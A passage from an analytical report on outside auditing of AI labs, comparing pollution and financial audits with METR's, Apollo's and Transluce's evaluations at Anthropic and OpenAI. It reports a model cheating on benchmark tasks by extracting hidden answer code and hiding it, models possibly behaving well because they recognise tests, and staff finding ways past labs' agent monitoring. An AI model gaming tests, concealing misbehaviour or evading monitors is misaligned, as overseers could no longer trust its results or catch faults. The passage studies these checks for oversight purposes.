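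3. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

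For each pollutant, the researchers scored accuracy as:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

A score of 0 means the two readings agree, and a negative score means the auditor reported less pollution than the colleges found. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much readings usually vary, puts different pollutants on the same scale. Rechecking one reading in five is a serious threat to an auditor who repeatedly invents results. If each visit had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have about an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

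Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% broke it. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously alike, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A figure just under the limit makes a plant look legal without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, presumably because making up a typical number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

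Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

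About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Air pollution did not clearly change. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it.

Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits how the board punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed what factories did where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

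### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so their results can't show the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor on a fixed fee would gain from a reputation for leniency. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep inventing them and still collect the higher fee. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that reform. But the researchers did not randomly decide who got accuracy pay, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

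The basic lesson should apply to AI, because an evaluator that hopes for more work from a lab has the same reason to be lenient. The method is harder to copy. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment and should get roughly the same number, and it could likewise rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's benchmark tests. But the most important conclusions in an AI safety report are judgements, such as whether a model can replace a scarce weapons expert, and two honest experts may disagree about them. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion might teach them to guess what their colleagues will say.

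Gujarat also had dozens of firms that could do the same job, but few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and an evaluator chosen at random might lack the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments would make sense for AI. They also warn that their results cover only two years and one industry's regulation in one state. Over a longer period, for example, the people doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

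### Enron and the regulator of auditors

Financial auditing offers a much longer record of companies paying their own auditors. By the time Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s, most listed American companies were already buying them. The best-known failure involved Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it left off its balance sheet. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts.

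Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could lose both if it fell out with Enron, and it sometimes had to audit arrangements it had helped design. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but they noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account.

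In other fields, auditors often have to take special precautions if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Enron would not have triggered such a rule, because its $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But Enron mattered a great deal to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account, and a limit based on the whole firm's revenue would not have detected the pressure on them.

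Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. It also moved the hiring of the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors. But the company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, a rule Congress did not adopt.

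The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients annually and smaller ones at least every three years. According to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), its staff reviewed parts of more than 800 audits by 171 firms in 2024. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky and some at random, and the firm has no say.

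Inspectors' most serious finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, which doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. They made this finding in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) did better. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) puts their combined rate at 12% in 2020, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024.

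Auditing is a mature profession, but its inspection results are still poor. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they chose in 2025. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of the six largest international networks, with contributions from regulators in 52 jurisdictions. It found problems in 35% of inspected audits, down from 47% in 2014 but up from 26% in 2022. These rates probably exaggerate how common problems are across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, also cautions that inspections are not a full assessment of a firm.

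### A sudden improvement

In August 2026, the PCAOB published much better inspection results for the Big Four. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives a combined deficiency rate of 8% for the 2025 inspections. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, and the firm attributed the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post estimates a 1 in 6,000 chance that EY's improvement was due to chance alone. An audit firm can privately challenge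 a draft finding with the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the board finished EY's report about nine weeks after those on Deloitte and KPMG. The post concedes that its explanation is speculative.

Penalties became rarer too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five afterwards. The regulator may have become softer, but cases take a long time to prepare, and the change of leadership could have delayed some of them. Audits could also have improved while the inspectors became less strict. The law keeps the draft reports and the firms' challenges confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Readers of the PCAOB's reports therefore have much the same difficulty as readers of an AI company's system card.

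### Wirecard, PIP and what an audit promises

Even an independent auditor can be fooled if it relies on evidence that its client controls. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years, EY accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of the money instead of checking directly with the bank. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of the country's most important companies.

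Brundage and colleagues blame both the Enron and Wirecard scandals on auditors' reliance on large clients. At Wirecard, the auditor's failure to ask the bank seems at least as important, and a different payment model would not necessarily have fixed that. An AI auditor who accepts a lab's own list of its test runs makes a similar mistake. It is safer to get the records directly from the computers that ran the tests.

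Auditors promise "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no large misstatements, whether from fraud or error. They check samples and can miss a well-hidden deception. Many people believe that a clean audit means there was no fraud, and accountants call the difference between this belief and what auditors promise the expectations gap.

Product certificates can mislead in the same way. The certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the design documents and quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), whose breast implants carried the CE mark. In eight visits between 1998 and 2008, it never examined the implants or the company's business records, although invoices and delivery notes might have revealed that PIP was using industrial silicone. A woman who saw the CE mark might still have assumed that someone had tested the implants.

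In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. French appeal courts still later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The certificate gave women with the implants much less assurance than it appeared to. An AI company could create the same misunderstanding by advertising that its model had "passed an independent audit" when the auditor had checked only that staff followed the company's own safety framework.

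### Requirements for an independent check

Someone other than the audited company should choose the auditor, or at least be able to stop the company from dropping one that reports bad news. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list for several years at a time. If companies continue to choose their own auditors, standard contract terms would make it harder for them to shop for a lenient one. Leaving the choice to independent directors, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, is better than leaving it to managers, but directors also have reason to prefer good news.

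An auditor's fee and its chance of future work should not depend on its findings. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and people who move between a lab and an auditor to wait before working on that lab's audits. Limits on income from one client are harder to apply. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, above the usual limit of 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have other kinds of client.

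Auditors need access to original records, to the versions of the model that people actually use, and to staff who can speak without fear of punishment. A lab has real secrets, but it can protect them as companies negotiating a merger often do, by letting a small team examine sensitive files in a closed environment and keeping that team out of decisions where the information could give someone an unfair advantage. The lab, in turn, should never see the auditor's private test questions. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the lab.

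The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft and ask the auditor to remove details that would help an attacker, but not to rewrite the conclusions or block publication. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the board and relevant executives would receive the full report, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over what to leave out.

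Auditors need oversight too, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards subject to final government approval, have a second team repeat some audits with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do bad work. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. Recent events at the PCAOB are a good argument for this, since a single government replaced almost the whole board. Money would be another obstacle. The PCAOB's budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), and an AI body would have to compete with the labs for staff.

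Finally, a bad finding must have consequences. The PCAOB at first keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private. If the firm doesn't address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, the board publishes them, as it did for one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). A similar rule would let an AI company fix a security flaw before attackers heard about it, though 12 months is far too long for a model that could be replaced in weeks. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's certification lapse or be downgraded when the company makes an important change. For findings about serious dangers, somebody would also need the power to make the company act, as Gujarat's regulator had when it cut off a factory's electricity.

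### The four AI assurance levels

Even an auditor who meets all these requirements can't check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still find that a lab's safeguards are very poor.

The feasibility dates and costs in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

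| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company states, including that staff follow the written procedures | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
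| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

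In September, Anthropic reported a score of 0.81 on a virology task. An AAL-1 auditor could put its own virology questions to the model to see whether the score was plausible, but would mostly accept Anthropic's account of how it ran the original test. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for signs that it had picked the most favourable results, and confirm that the model tested was the one in use. An AAL-2 audit might also have uncovered the missing filters on contractors' conversations, but only if the auditor had sampled that system.

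An AAL-3 auditor would also look for models the company had not disclosed, partly by accounting for its computing power. If a lab's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and its declared projects explained only 70, the auditor would ask about the other 30. At AAL-4, auditors would also check that the computing records were genuine, including by testing samples of the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China in which each side would assume the other might cheat.

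They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This is a reasonable start, but neither level is designed to catch a company determined to lie, as Enron, Wirecard and PIP were. AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Both levels are better suited to finding carelessness, which still matters. Several of the 2026 incidents involved badly configured test environments and failed monitoring, and none required a company to fake its records.

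The levels are largely untested. Brundage and colleagues reported "very high uncertainty" about the levels' costs, and their later dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. It is unclear whether two auditors using the same level would reach the same conclusion about the same lab. The paper proposes measuring this, but until somebody does, an AAL-2 certificate from one auditor may not provide the same assurance as one from another.

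### Who else could pay

At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They list several other ways to fund audits but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted progress on these alternatives by the end of 2026.

Insurers or business customers could pay for outside checks, but both would care most about their own losses and less about dangers that mainly affect other people. Each customer would also be tempted to let the others pay.

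Some evidence suggests that a credit rating agency is stricter when the people who use its ratings pay for them. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid for by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment up front. This reduces the temptation to pay only for a good rating, but the company still chooses which agency to hire next time.

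A regulator could instead collect money from all the labs and use it to pay auditors it assigns, which would be closest to the Gujarat experiment. The cost need not be a serious obstacle, since an audit costing $3 million a year would take 0.03% of a lab's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies, so the audit firms it inspects can't reduce its budget by refusing to pay.

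An industry body could also run the fund, and might set it up sooner because it would not have to wait for a law. But if the labs controlled that body, they could jointly choose a lenient auditor.

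## Who checks AI companies now, and what they have found

A few non-profits, companies and government institutes check AI labs, and each has to agree its terms with the lab. No American authority assigns evaluators to labs, and no common fund pays them. Until autumn 2026, evaluators mostly got remote access to a model and some documents, under a confidentiality agreement. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

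### The evaluators

METR, based in Berkeley, California, has the fullest public record. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors pay instead. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

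METR lists 15 reports on specific models since March 2023, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Every listed report on an American model therefore depended on the developer's cooperation.

The other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studies how models behave, and the company Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

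Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for this work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, so Accenture has other business with Anthropic to protect, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

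Two governments have their own testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. Taxpayers fund both, so they don't depend on the labs for money. In September 2025, OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day.

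Government testers still need companies to give them access to models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. The newsletter Transformer calls the state of government evaluations "broken" in the title of its article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Both institutes mainly test models, not how a company works, so their checks reach at most AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose.

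### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the deepest access any lab has announced for independent evaluators. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. The company set no end date for the access, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September would be ongoing.

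METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers about the cuts and say whether it considers them justified. The other evaluators working with Anthropic get less access and more limited rights to publish.

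Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR has similar day-to-day access, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can demand records and penalise the bank, and METR can do neither to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has given METR.

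These terms are enough for AAL-2, at which an auditor tests samples of the company's evidence and interviews its staff. Years of access might support AAL-3, but only if METR could also see all the relevant models and records and monitor them continuously.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

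Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider can look for evidence against these specific claims more easily than against a general statement that risk is low.

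Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities and sample the run's records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

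Goodfire, by contrast, will help analyse and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent evidence about them.

METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs. The main published terms compare as follows:

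| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests; many transcripts |
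| Publication | METR's own assessments | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Company's control over the text | Can redact narrow, agreed categories; no veto | Can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of any non-public information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit before the company fixes it, but a long delay could make a finding useless because labs replace their models quickly.

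Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Internal models most need checking, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved them, but the public will learn the least about them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings and can hear disputes over access or redactions. The committee could act on a bad result without making it public.

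### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who thought the assessors' scopes were very narrow. She said only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

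Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

The confirmation rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. But an employee who wants to report a problem privately will hesitate if the evaluator has to tell the company first. Contract engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant went directly to regulators, which is how the regulators learned that operators were sleeping on shift.

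OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the assessors have what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

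Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was running the pilots, since nobody had forced it to, and he thought the choice of evaluators was good. But he concluded that the pilots did not fulfil Altman's pledge, which seems right. Apollo's work could reach AAL-2 within its four claims. Transluce's is closer to AAL-1, though it has some features of AAL-2, such as access to the models' raw reasoning and to records of past tests. METR's could reach AAL-2 for one training run, if the sampling is as free as OpenAI describes.

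### Anthropic's report on sabotage

Under the older, lighter arrangements, Anthropic published a report in February 2026 on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR reviewed the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. It also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

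METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests. The model might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that surfaced elsewhere. METR suspected that similar misbehaviour remained undiscovered.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so the review supports the claim that the risk was low in March more strongly than it supports the decision to launch in February.

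The check, which fits AAL-1, was a careful reading of Anthropic's case, based mostly on evidence that Anthropic supplied. A reviewer in this position can find a weak argument or a contradiction, but is unlikely to discover a test that the company never mentioned.

Other reviews had mixed results too. In October 2025, METR examined Anthropic's earlier pilot report on sabotage and found that, on balance, the company's public reasons justified its redactions and that the public version marked them accurately. In May 2026, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) published a second version of that review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside review can improve a company's report even when the reviewer cannot require corrections.

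### Attacks on the labs' monitoring

METR has also tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside the labs for misbehaviour. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new ways to evade the monitoring.

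These results need less interpretation than a verdict on overall risk, because if an outsider gets past a monitor, the company can repeat the attack and fix the flaw. The exercises can't show how many flaws remain, but they suggest that a small team with real access can learn a good deal in three weeks.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had less success measuring what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. The company also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its safety practices.

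METR's test gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

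| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the testers drop the four cheating attempts. Dropping them also leaves only six results. When METR dropped Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval was more than five years of full-time work.

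METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's opinion is informed and probably correct, but it does not independently confirm OpenAI's results because it is partly based on them.

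METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's misbehaviour, including attempts to conceal it, and had told METR about the incidents. That suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be either better behaved or better at hiding misbehaviour, and that testing shortly before release could not settle which. To find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

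OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR said the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions or tone. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still called the exercise an excellent step forward. The evaluation reaches AAL-1 at most.

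### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

METR went furthest in checking Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A doubling in the rate of progress is central to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so it matters whether the speedup is close to twofold.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more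 than "less than two".

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

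The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

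The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could be sure whether the true figure was above or below 2. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. METR's criticism is therefore well founded even if the true figure turns out to be 1.9. It is also narrower than some headlines suggested, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

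Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since describing how one lab doubled its pace might help others do the same. METR freely published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

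But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but none outside Anthropic could examine it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The October terms, as written, give it a narrower right, but Anthropic still considers some information too sensitive to publish, including details of training and computing power, so it is unclear how much more readers would have seen under those terms.

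This is the closest to AAL-2 of the assessments METR has published about a lab. The team spent months on it, interviewed staff and analysed Anthropic's data. But METR studied a single question, and Lorica points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### How much these checks can support

The evaluators are few and their teams are small. METR's work on acceleration took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). The nuclear industry's institute assigns about 20 people for five to six weeks to inspect one plant, or 100 person-weeks or more if all of them work throughout. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the checks on two of the leading labs.

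METR has tried to cover more companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment window was one month. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Comparing four labs under similar terms is useful, but a month is short even for AAL-1, and companies can avoid the comparison by not taking part.

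Timing also limits what evaluators can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many dangers depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo gains work if labs accept this argument, but the incidents of 2026 support it.

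Better access won't be enough while test methods are so immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

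She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluator's work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Her proposal is persuasive, but it conflicts with the terms that evaluators have had to accept. METR had its best access on the question of research acceleration, but the public saw the least of the important evidence on that question.

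Personal ties are another concern. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside, and concludes that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic.

METR discloses these ties, takes no fees, and has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. For example, it said that Anthropic's risk report understated the pace of research, which an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would be unlikely to say. Still, even disclosed friendships can influence which suspicions a person thinks are worth pursuing. Few people outside this circle know how to test frontier models, so a strict ban on such ties might leave hardly anyone to do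 the work.

Evaluators also have to protect what the labs show them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. Working on a lab's own premises and computers reduces this risk, but gives the lab more control over what the evaluator can take away and analyse later.

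In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The White House accord, however, lets a company appoint either an external auditor or an evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. A lab could therefore meet the December deadline with a six-week evaluation whose results it can partly redact.

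## Whether outside checks should be compulsory: laws, bills and objections

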